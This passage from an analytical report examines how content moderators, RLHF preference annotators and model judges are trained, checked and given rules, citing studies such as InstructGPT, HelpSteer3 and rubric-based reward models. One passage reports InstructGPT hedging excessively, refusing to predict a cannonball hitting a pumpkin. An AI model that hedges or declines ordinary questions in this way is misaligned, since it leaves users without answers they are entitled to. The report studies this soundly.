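Newton reports that official changes usually arrived every other Wednesday and extra guidance almost daily. In January 2019, Facebook told moderators to consider recent breakups when judging posts that expressed hatred of a gender. "I hate all men" still broke the rules, but a post that said the same thing after mentioning a breakup no longer did. A moderator who remembered the old rule perfectly could therefore make the wrong decision about the second post.

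Moderators also had trouble telling which instructions were current. Facebook posted some guidance on an internal network that ranked posts partly by how much attention they received, and six current or former workers said they had made mistakes after seeing outdated guidance at the top. In another case, moderators followed the nudity rules and removed a famous photo of the actor Burt Reynolds. Facebook told the press the next day that the removal was a mistake but took four days to tell the moderators, according to BuzzFeed News' *Burt's Bush And XXXTentacion's Death*. A drop in accuracy scores during those days might have looked like drift, even though the moderators were applying the rules as they had learned them.

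### Models that read the policy

Companies have traditionally trained automated moderation systems on labelled posts. In 2020, Facebook's systems had learned from hundreds of thousands of examples, but they removed hate speech without human review only when it closely matched a common type of attack or something moderators had removed before. A policy change can make many of the existing labels wrong. Newer models instead read the policy along with each post, so a company can change the rules by editing the policy.

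A model might appear to follow a written policy while relying on a general idea of what is offensive. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *CoPE* by training a small model on policies that contradict one another. The same post might break a strict hate speech policy and comply with a permissive one, so the model could get both labels right only by using the policy text. They tested the model on posts and policy variations that it hadn't seen in training.

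The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged posts that broke the policy with the share of violations the model flagged.

| | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

GPT-4o is an old model, and the CoPE team produced most of these test labels by the same process as the training labels. On an outside set of hate speech examples, the two models tied at 84%. But CoPE's results suggest that a model can learn to apply written policies in general, and may then need no labels for a similar new policy. Suto and Nádas suggested something similar about biology raters, whose accuracy depended more on general education than on marking experience.

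The method works only with unusually explicit policies. Chakrabarti and colleagues wanted agreement of at least 0.9 between people who applied a policy independently. They had an AI labelling tool apply two paraphrases of each policy and revised the wording until the two sets of labels nearly matched. They also left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. Real platforms need both kinds of rule. Facebook's definition of satire, for example, refers to intent.

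Labels can also supply something that policy text doesn't. OpenAI, which released the policy-reading model gpt-oss-safeguard in 2025, acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. Those labels may show how a company settles cases that its policy leaves open, or they may just familiarise the classifier with the kinds of post it will see. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that on an internal OpenAI test with multiple policies, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard was 46.3% accurate, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5.

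The most direct test of unfamiliar rules comes from Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*. They gave models 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each with three policies, and asked which rules the conversation broke. The simplest policies contained rules that a model could judge separately. The next added exceptions and conditions. The third kept this structure but expressed it through invented concepts, so that models couldn't rely on familiar ideas about safety. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, identified exactly the right set of violations this often:

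| | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of rules | 16 | 29 | 33 |
| Judging the whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Judging one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

Longer policies give a model more chances to make a mistake. If errors on different rules are independent, the first two results in the middle row both imply about 96% accuracy per rule, so length alone could explain the fall from 54% to 35%. But it can't explain the fall to 12.9%, because a model with 96% accuracy per rule would get a 33-rule policy completely right about 30% of the time. GPT-5.5 handled exceptions better when it judged one rule at a time with the relevant context already organised, but it did no better with invented concepts, which suggests that the concepts themselves were the problem.

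Errors in the reference labels could explain part of the fall. Zhang and colleagues took the labels from a majority vote of three language models, which may also have struggled with the invented concepts. Experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they checked, but if even 3% were wrong, a perfect judge would match all 33 only 37% of the time. The experiment also didn't test people, who might find the invented policies just as confusing.

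More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 most with the invented concepts and hardly at all with separate rules. An unfamiliar rule may therefore take longer to apply even when the learner needs no more examples, which is a problem for a moderator who has 30 seconds per post. The models also sometimes treated a statement that a chatbot had quoted or rejected as one it endorsed, and Facebook's human moderators have made a similar mistake.

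Meanwhile, AI was already doing half of Meta's content review in June, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta wanted AI to do more than 90% of the review for some types of content by the end of the year, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* reports (The News International, 2026).

In November, Meta said the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations in its latest tests. In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts that employees described much worse performance, saying the systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts they shouldn't have. Both accounts could be true, because a better average can hide worse results in some languages. Staff cuts had also left fewer people to correct the mistakes.

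### Do unfamiliar rules take more supervision?

A natural hypothesis is that learners need more supervision when the rules they must learn are further from their priors. Content moderation seems to support this. Moderators train for weeks on rules that can contradict their instincts, and even after that training, the Phoenix site usually missed its target.

Learning theory predicts that unfamiliar rules take more labels to learn, though the increase may be smaller than one would expect. If we permit 10% errors and a 5% chance of failure, the formula from earlier in the report implies that a learner who initially gives the correct rule a one-in-ten chance needs at most about 53 labels. One who gives it a one-in-a-million chance needs at most about 168. Reducing the permitted errors from 10% to 2% multiplies either figure by five, so a strict accuracy target can add more labels than a large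 difference in priors.

Moderators do face strict targets. The 95% target in Phoenix is well above the 70% exact agreement that NAEP requires on its longer scales, although agreement is easier when the main choice is whether to remove a post. The stakes may also justify longer training, since a wrong decision can silence someone or leave a threat online.

The number of rules is another explanation. If Facebook had 300 rules, 80 hours would come to 16 minutes per rule, half as long as Attali's trainees spent on a single scoring scale. But trainers can cover the obvious rules quickly, so they may spend hours on the strange ones. In another pilot described by Murphy and Cacace, moderators who concentrated on a few types of violation for six months became more accurate and wrongly removed fewer posts. The rules presumably became no more intuitive, so this suggests that the number of rules matters.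 However, specialists also get more practice with each rule, and the audit again gives no figures.

Frequent changes could explain the cost as well, since moderators have to keep learning even if each new rule is easy.

We can't separate these explanations by observation because the same rules tend to be counterintuitive, complicated and unstable. Facebook's rule about female drivers conflicted with common sense, required a distinction between groups and subsets, and later changed. Companies also don't publish how many examples moderators need to learn each rule. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for that number because many reported posts are harmless, and common sense is probably enough to judge them. A moderator could judge nearly all of those correctly and still misjudge most posts where the policy and common sense disagree.

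An experiment could isolate the effect of distance. One group would learn Facebook's old rule, which protects a group only if all its traits are on the list. Another would learn to protect any group with at least one trait on the list, a rule that is just as short but gives the intuitive answer for black children. Both groups would see the same posts and train to the same accuracy, and the rules wouldn't change. If the first group needed many more examples, the number of rules, rule changes and the stakes couldn't explain the difference. Half of each group would also see the rule in writing, because one clear sentence might remove most of the difference.

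## How AI developers train and check preference annotators

Annotators who compare chatbot responses get much the same supervision as essay raters and content moderators. They read instructions, practise with feedback and must pass tests to stay. This supervision affects a reward model only through the labels the annotators produce. Developers usually describe a preference dataset by its number of labels, but a reward model could learn a different standard from the same number of labels if the annotators were trained differently.

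In a 2019 project that included summarising text, Ziegler and other researchers gave annotators instructions and about 100 example comparisons, Coyne notes. The annotators liked the resulting summaries, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. The annotators had favoured summaries that copied passages from the original, and the model had learned to do the same.

### Summarising Reddit posts

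OpenAI's next summarisation project supervised annotators much more closely, as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Annotators chose the better of two short summaries of a Reddit post. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few annotators, then drafted instructions for a larger group.

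The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance, starting with whether the summary represented the post well. They gave no firm rule for weighing one quality against another and said annotators would learn to do this "through practice and feedback".

New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough could stay. During live work, annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they read the post, because a reader who already knows the story may not notice that a summary is ambiguous. Between 10% and 20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare annotators and show them where they disagreed. The researchers also ran a chat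 room, held office hours and video calls, and fired the weakest performers.

The project produced 64,832 comparisons. At least 21 annotators took part, judging by responses to a voluntary survey. On a subset that researchers also labelled, annotators agreed with a researcher 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error are too wide to say that the annotators did better. But the annotators seem to have learned about as much of the standard as the researchers themselves shared, so they had little more to learn from training until the researchers settled their own differences. When researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of that rise may come from correcting oversights and some from persuading each other.

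Across the training data, two annotators agreed 72% of the time. On pairs that enough people had labelled, a single annotator matched the researchers 72% of the time, and a majority of three matched them 77% of the time. The 77% is close to the 78% expected if all pairs were equally hard and errors were independent, which suggests that much of the disagreement was ordinary error. The researchers still usually collected one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs.

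They also checked whether annotators' judgments drifted over time. Most batches included comparisons between the original human-written summaries and those of an early model, and the share of choices that went to the human-written ones stayed about constant. This check could detect a shift shared by all annotators, but only if it changed how often they preferred one kind of summary to the other.

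### InstructGPT

Two years later, OpenAI applied the method to almost any written request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors after a four-part screening. Candidates flagged sensitive content and ranked responses, and the researchers compared these flags and rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded the answers out of 7. Finally, candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech. The researchers used rough cutoffs of 75% agreement and a grade of 6, but made the final choice subjectively.

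The researchers trained the contractors, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a chat room. They kept the team small partly to make this communication easier. During the project, they changed the instructions from putting helpfulness first when labelling training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished models. A contractor who followed the evaluation instructions perfectly would therefore have mislabelled some of the training data.

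One instruction to annotators can affect thousands of labels. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward humility about the limits of the model's knowledge, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict this accurately.

The reward model's training set contained 33,207 rankings of four to nine responses each, or between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties.

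The screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired through the same companies without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening evidently isn't necessary for high agreement, but it may still have been useful because it selected people who agreed with the researchers and noticed sensitive content. Unscreened annotators can agree with one another because they all overlook the same problem.

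Ouyang and colleagues also tested how much of what a reward model learned was specific to the people who trained it. They divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. The small gap suggests that the models had mostly learned criteria the contractors shared. All the contractors had passed the same screening and read the same instructions, so the result doesn't show how widely other people share those criteria. But the unscreened group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the contractors did, which suggests that at least some of the criteria were common even without screening.

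### More recent pipelines

Some recent projects formally test their annotators. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, reports that annotators had to rate and rank 100 samples that experts had already labelled. Only those who agreed with the experts often enough could continue. Prompts on controversial or toxic topics went to staff with additional training.

For *HPSv3* (2025), a model that predicts which images people prefer, annotators had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs of images. Someone who agreed with the artists 80% of the time in the long run would have a 63% chance of passing, and someone who agreed 70% of the time would have a 24% chance. People who guessed would pass less than 1% of the time, so the test is good at excluding them, but it is not very precise about anyone else.

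*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA that relies more on what annotators already know. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions worked on its 40,476 samples. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge answers about science, work experience as a software engineer to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in languages other than English. Three to five people judged each sample and explained their choice in a sentence or two.

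Even at five judgments per sample, each person would average fewer than 32 judgments, compared with about 830 training rankings for each InstructGPT contractor. That gives an annotator little chance to learn a standard from feedback on live work. Developers who select people with degrees and experience are relying on training that someone else paid for.

The companies that manage annotators may also influence the labels. Annotators hired through Scale AI, who labeled everything except the multilingual samples, tended to say one response was clearly better, while those from another company, Translated, gave more near-ties. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained people to give stronger judgments, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the responses.

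The largest AI companies disclose much less about their annotators. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) searched the public documents for six families of models and found that most of the information about annotators came from early projects. In the table, "undisclosed" means the audit found no information on that point.

| | Labels | Instructions | Feedback | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
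| Summaries, 2020 (Stiennon and colleagues) | 64,832 comparisons | Six criteria in rough order, with an example | Researchers' choices and reasons in training, shared questions, calls | Speed and agreement with researchers |
| InstructGPT, 2022 (Ouyang and colleagues) | 33,207 rankings | Detailed and revised during the project | Chat room with researchers | Four-part screening |
| Llama 2, 2023 (Chalkidis) | About 1.4 million comparisons | Separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety | Undisclosed | Undisclosed for preference annotators |
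| HelpSteer3, 2025 (Wang and colleagues) | 40,476 samples, 3–5 judgments each | Guidelines, with additions for code and other languages | Written reasons from annotators; removal of weak performers | Degree, work experience or fluency for specialist subjects |
| Claude 4, 2025 (Chalkidis) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Outside companies manage workers; criteria undisclosed |
| GPT-5, 2025 (Chalkidis) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

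Chalkidis also found that developers seldom explain what annotators should do when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. So for the newest systems in the table, nobody outside the companies can work out what the standard was or how much supervision it took to teach it.

Developers have also handed much of the labelling to language models, which need supervision too. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), software finds human-labelled pairs similar to the one a model is about to judge and shows them to the model as examples. This is like giving an essay rater a new set of anchors for every essay. Its developers asked for comparisons instead of scores because they thought it was impractical to hold people and models to one scoring scale.

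### Agreement after filtering

The weighted kappa of 0.89 that Wang and colleagues report for HelpSteer3 isn't comparable with the 73% agreement in the OpenAI projects. They kept only the three judgments on each sample that agreed best, then discarded samples on which even those three were far apart, which raised the kappa.

Filtering like this can produce high agreement even among annotators who choose at random. Suppose five people choose between two responses by flipping coins. At least three must make the same choice, so keeping the three who agree most always gives perfect agreement. The effect is less extreme in HelpSteer3 because it had six levels of preference, and its annotators surely weren't guessing. But the 0.89 measures agreement among the labels kept after filtering, and is weak evidence of how often two annotators would have agreed beforehand. Wang and colleagues list filtering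 among the reasons for the high figure.

Filtering also changes which questions a dataset contains. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots apply a user's stored preferences in the right situations, keeps only cases on which all three annotators agreed. It excludes, for example, unusual formatting in a formal message, which some annotators found easier to read and others found inappropriate. Dropping such cases makes a model's errors easier to interpret, but a reward model trained on data filtered this way would learn nothing about questions on which people disagree.

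### When annotators should match reference labels

Whether disagreement is a fault depends on what the annotators are for. Coyne's three roles for them (extending the designers' judgment, providing evidence, and exercising authority on behalf of a population) call for different procedures:

| | Whom to select | How to check labels | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Designers' reference labels, agreement | Treat it as noise |
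| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Agreement | Usually take the majority view |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know what the public thinks | Avoid reference labels and agreement | Record the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Avoid reference labels and agreement | Settle it by a fair procedure |

Coyne classifies both OpenAI projects as extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgment. Testing annotators against the researchers' labels was therefore the right procedure.

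A 2022 project at Anthropic, which published about 160,000 comparisons, came closer to the evidence role. Its researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, in the hope that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for less checking. But the researchers also discussed hard cases with annotators in a chat channel, which Coyne thinks made the annotators' judgments less independent than the researchers wanted. These discussions may have been unavoidable, since annotators will sometimes misunderstand the task if nobody answers their questions.

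Reference labels do more serious damage in the authority role. Suppose 60% of the public leans one way on a set of contested questions and 40% leans the other. A developer recruits a representative sample but admits only people who match its own labels on at least 15 of 20 such questions. If majority members match 85% of the time and minority members 60%, 93% of the majority and 13% of the minority will pass. The minority shrinks from 40% of applicants to 8% of annotators. Nobody has changed their mind, but on a question that divides the two sides completely, agreement between two annotators rises from 52% to 85%.

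If a developer screened its annotators and then described them as representing the public, it would claim a legitimacy that the screening had removed. Coyne warns that this can also shift responsibility, because the company can attribute a decision it controlled to the public.

A good argument for extension is that somebody remains clearly responsible for what the system does. Coyne recommends it for matters such as tone, where a company is entitled to its own style, and recommends authority for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a position or decline to answer. Vague instructions can make it unclear which role an annotator has. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to check that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator might have applied company policy, community standards or a personal view, and some of the resulting disagreement would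 have been about what the question meant.

### Whether annotators have stable preferences

All three roles assume that annotators have a judgment to give. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often don't. Surveys have shown since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that the same person may answer differently a few months later. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

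Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses out of 100. In 136 of 683 cases where someone had scored nearly identical exchanges twice, the scores were at least 15 points apart. One annotator saw the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a polite reply, three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 contradictory scores for exactly identical exchanges and classified 25 as reflecting no real preference and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They based this partly on their own judgment of whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about, so the proportions are rough. Careless scoring is also less worrying for greetings than for medical advice.

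In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When someone rated two wordings of the same prompt, the ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another.

The natural reply is that such noise averages out. Suppose 30% of labels are coin flips and the rest favour the better response 90% of the time. The better response then wins 78% of comparisons, so a reward model will still rank it higher. Each label carries about 0.24 bits, compared with 0.53 without the coin flips, so the developer needs roughly twice as many labels for the same information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept a version of this reply for weak preferences, saying that training on someone's choices can be reasonable if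 that person would choose A over B in three-quarters of contexts.

In OpenAI's summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still improved the reward model, and that removing the workers who agreed least with others didn't help. Even poor labels seem to have contained some useful information, at least about summaries.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that lean in one direction, though, and Ghafouri and colleagues present evidence of such errors. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But the link between consistency and severity may be partly arithmetic, because someone who gives nearly every prompt 100 will look very consistent. A filter for consistency could therefore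 favour strict annotators whether or not they are more thoughtful. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

Framing can also bias annotators' choices. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to watch a video of a self-driving car behaving well, a video of it drifting between lanes and crashing, or no video. Participants then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. People who had seen the crashes chose caution more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The analysis also included only answers given with extreme confidence, which weakens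 the comparison because the videos could have affected confidence too.

Those annotators may have been reacting sensibly. A fast route along a cliff is a good choice for a skilled driver but a terrible one for a clumsy driver, so the best label depends on how capable the trained system will be. Dandekar and colleagues therefore recommend showing annotators representative examples of what the system can currently do. These examples are another form of supervision that a count of labels leaves out, and a developer could misuse them by showing only the system's successes.

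### When annotators' values differ

Some annotators disagree consistently and for good reasons. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could repeat their own answers every time, so asking them again would not reveal the problem. Developers could solve it by specifying the intended meaning in the instructions.

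Instructions can't resolve a disagreement about values in the same way. A user might ask whether to give up a job to care for a parent, and one response might stress family duty while the other stresses the user's own life. Two annotators may fully understand the instructions and both responses and still disagree about which advice is better. The developer could write a rule that favours one response, and after some practice the annotators would apply it with almost complete agreement. But their labels would then reflect the developer's answer, and the data would no longer show that the annotators themselves still disagree.

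It is hard to say how much disagreement in preference data is of this kind. Ouyang and colleagues had only one person label most comparisons, so they could not identify the questions that divided their contractors. They recognised that following the average annotator may be wrong when a response mainly affects a minority, and that no single system can match everyone's preferences. To measure this kind of disagreement, a developer would need several people to judge each pair, the same people to judge it again later, and a way to check that they all understood the criteria the same way.

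Standard reward models also lose this information when the training data contain it. If 60% of people always prefer response A and 40% always prefer B, the Bradley–Terry formula scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. The lead is the same if everyone is nearly indifferent and picks A 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning may then steer the language model toward A for all users. This would hardly matter if everyone were nearly indifferent, but if people were divided, 40% of them would repeatedly get the response they like less.

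Some researchers have tried to preserve disagreement among annotators. Coyne describes a 2022 method called jury learning, which models each annotator separately and lets a developer choose which groups should decide a question, and in what proportions. Its designers note that properly accounting for minority groups' labels makes a classifier of toxic comments look less accurate, because no single answer can satisfy everyone. Someone still has to choose the jury, and rater training has no method for choosing one.

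## Experiments on how much preference data models need and what pretraining supplies

It is hard to tell from a finished reward model how many of its labels were necessary, but researchers can find out by training the same model on different amounts of data, or different models on the same data. Nobody can repeat an essay rater's schooling with such changes, so experiments on models are an unusually direct way to test how much a learner's prior matters.

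### What more comparisons add

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The models were small, with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled all the comparisons, and the researchers treated its scores as the true quality of each response.

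To test a small reward model, they had it pick its favourite from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, then looked up the large model's score for that response. Picking from too many candidates can backfire, because some score well only by exploiting the small model's mistakes. The researchers therefore recorded the result for whichever number of candidates worked best. It rose with the number of comparisons, M, roughly as

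improvement = a + b√(ln M)

where a and b are constants. For the smallest model, this formula explained 99% of the variation in results, compared with 80% for a formula based on √M and 57% for a straight line.

Returns diminish quickly under this formula. Going from 600 comparisons to 6,000 gives 41% of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000, while the last 270,000 comparisons give 33%. Matching that total improvement a second time would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. This estimate is very uncertain, because a formula that uses ln M instead of its square root fits almost as well and gives 150 million.

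Aouad and colleagues derive their formula from a selection problem. If response quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 random responses is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so a learner can't choose better than the best of 2M, which is on average at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the mean. Excellent responses are rare, so each further improvement takes many times more data, even for a learner that makes no mistakes.

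The learner in this theory does not generalize to responses that nobody compared. For example, it never learns that clear answers tend to win. The real reward models must have learned some general patterns like this, because they chose well among responses to new prompts. The formula's good fit is therefore weak evidence that they learn the way the theory describes.

The experiment also varied the number of prompts. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. If preferences are at all like the marbles in Kemp and colleagues' model, the reward models would have learned much more from 600 comparisons spread over 600 prompts than from 600 on two. The study therefore measures the value of adding prompts, and it probably understates what a few hundred well-chosen comparisons can do.

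The labels came from a model, so they were also more consistent than people's. When Aouad and colleagues added random errors that changed about a third of the labels, the results still followed the formula fairly closely. But human annotators also make systematic errors, and a language model may find another language model's standard easier to learn than a human one. The researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work.

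The shape of the curve matters more than its exact formula for the comparison with essay raters. A developer who trains a model on a million comparisons may have needed only a small part of them to teach the basics of the standard, and used the rest to find slightly better responses. The number of comparisons a developer uses is therefore a poor estimate of the number a model needs. The study cannot establish that number, because it measured the quality of chosen responses, whereas a rater's qualifying test measures how often the rater's scores are right.

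### Turning 70 comparisons into a rubric

Developers can also use preference pairs to write a rubric. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, did this with pairs from HelpSteer3, the NVIDIA dataset. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model called Qwen3-32B reads a prompt and two responses, one of which people preferred, and writes criteria that would explain the preference.
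2. The model judges the same pair using those criteria. If it picks the wrong response, it revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. On HelpSteer3, the first drafts led to the right choice 86% of the time and the final versions 96%.
3. After every ten pairs, a program selects a varied set of criteria and drops those that repeat one another.
4. The process stops when new pairs no longer add anything new. This happened after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria.
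5. The method arranges the criteria under five headings, such as factual accuracy and compliance with the user's requirements.

The third step needs a way to measure repetition. The program converts each criterion into a vector, so that criteria with similar meanings point in similar directions. If the vectors have length one and form the columns of a matrix E, the coverage of a set of n criteria is

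coverage = ½ ln det(I + (4/n)EᵀE)

where I is the identity matrix. A single criterion has a coverage of 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves coverage at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. The program keeps adding whichever criterion raises coverage most. It ignores the preference labels at this stage, so it selects for variety and relies on the second step for accuracy.

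Xie and colleagues gave the finished rubric to a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and tested it on RewardBench2, where a judge usually has to find the best of four responses. With the rubric, the model was right 80.91% of the time, compared with 78.20% for a reward model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million preference pairs. Building the rubric took about 370,000 times fewer pairs, and the researchers conclude from this that preferences are highly compressible.

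The comparison looks less dramatic next to Qwen3-8B's results without the rubric:

| What Qwen3-8B received | RewardBench2 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 74.4% | 81.8% |
| Five example pairs | 72.6% | 79.3% |
| A prompt people wrote for another benchmark | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| The rubric from 70 pairs | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| Training on 26 million pairs | 78.2% | 82.0% |

The rubric raised Qwen3-8B's score on RewardBench2 by about 6.5 points, and the model achieved the rest of its score without it. The model had also been through preference training before the experiment. The hand-written prompt, which used no preference pairs, raised the score by 4.6 points, although it helped much less on average across the four benchmarks.

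The 370,000-fold saving therefore counts only the preference pairs used in the last step. It leaves out pretraining, Qwen3-8B's earlier preference training, and the training of the larger Qwen3-32B, which wrote the rubric. It also leaves out the compute needed to apply the rubric. On RewardBench2, Qwen3-8B reasoned through each question ten times and took a majority vote, while a conventional reward model scores each response once. Still, a developer who already has a capable judge and wants to adapt it to a familiar standard does need far fewer preference pairs.

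The labels can't have supplied much of the rubric. Seventy comparisons carry at most 70 bits, while the rubric runs to several hundred words, or thousands of bits at roughly one bit per letter. Most of its content must have come from Qwen3-32B and from the text of the prompts and responses. The rubric's instructions include checking names, numbers and dates, following the requested format, and removing filler, most of which any experienced teacher could have suggested.

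Who supplied the labels also made little difference. A rubric from pairs labelled by GPT-4 scored 80.5%, and the scores of rubrics from five different samples of human-labelled pairs had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. If the model had been learning an unfamiliar standard from the labels, changing them should have mattered more. But the benchmarks reward familiar qualities such as accuracy, so we can't infer from these results how many pairs a model would need to learn a company's peculiar house style.

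How much the rubric helps also depends on the judge. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on RewardBench2 only from 43.8% to 45.4%, possibly because the model was too weak to apply the criteria. By comparison, a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B and trained on roughly 40 million pairs scored 86.5%. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 86.7% without the rubric and 86.9% with it, probably because it was already applying most of the criteria.

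### When rubrics mislead

A model that has learned the criteria well enough might not need any labels to write a rubric. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) tested this with two judges, each trained on 5,000 preference pairs. The judges wrote a new rubric for every pair of responses without being shown which one people preferred. The table gives their average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
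|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| Rubric the model wrote itself | 52.8% | 75.6% |
| Rubric from Qwen3-32B | 70.4% | 78.4% |

The weaker judge became less accurate when it wrote its own rubric, while the stronger one improved slightly. To find out why, Kawabata and Sugawara had GPT-5 grade several rubrics for each of 300 hard pairs. Qwen3-8B judged 61% of these pairs correctly without a rubric, 75% with good rubrics and 49% with bad ones.

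This contrast is partly circular. GPT-5 graded each rubric partly by how well it distinguished the preferred response from the other one, so a good rubric almost by definition pointed to the right answer. But the harm from bad rubrics matters because a judge in normal use doesn't know which response is preferred and so can't use that to reject them. Xie and colleagues tested their criteria against known preferences before using them, and a small number of labels may be enough for this kind of check.

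To solve this, Kawabata and Sugawara generated 16 rubrics for each pair and kept the one that most increased the judge's confidence in the correct answer and the one that most reduced it. They trained a rubric writer to produce the helpful kind and a judge to recognise the misleading kind, which it could then ignore. When 90% of the rubrics were bad, the trained Qwen3-8B judge was right 70% of the time, compared with 52% for a Qwen3-8B judge without this training. The full system averaged 78.5% over the four benchmarks, about the same as Qwen3-8B with rubrics from the model four times its size.

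*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model needs little training to write useful rubrics. A Qwen3-8B judge averaged 76.4% accuracy on three benchmarks without rubrics and 85.6% with rubrics from a model trained on 1,000 examples. With 12,000 training examples, the judge's accuracy was 86.0%. The training examples came from a model with 235 billion parameters, so a small number of examples again transferred abilities that a larger model already had.

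The nine-point gain also depends on a weak baseline. Liu and colleagues' judge scored 79.7% without rubrics on the original RewardBench and 90.4% with them. Xie and colleagues got 92.9% there from Qwen3-8B without any rubric, by having it reason before answering and taking a majority vote of five answers. Much of the gain that Liu and colleagues attribute to rubrics might therefore be achievable just by giving the judge more compute.

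Rubrics written for a single pair can also give away the answer. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the rubric writer saw two summaries, one of which broke off mid-sentence, and wrote a rubric requiring a summary that was not cut off. The rule is sensible, but the writer chose it after spotting the flaw and so passed that information on to the judge. The same may be true of the rubrics that raised Tulu3-8B's accuracy by 15 points, since Qwen3-32B had also read both responses before writing them. Xie and colleagues' single fixed rubric is a better test of whether a judge can apply a general standard.

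### Different models, same preferences

If a learner's prior matters, two models with different pretraining should learn different things from the same labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that they do. The researchers asked ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama, questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each score every word in its vocabulary as an answer.

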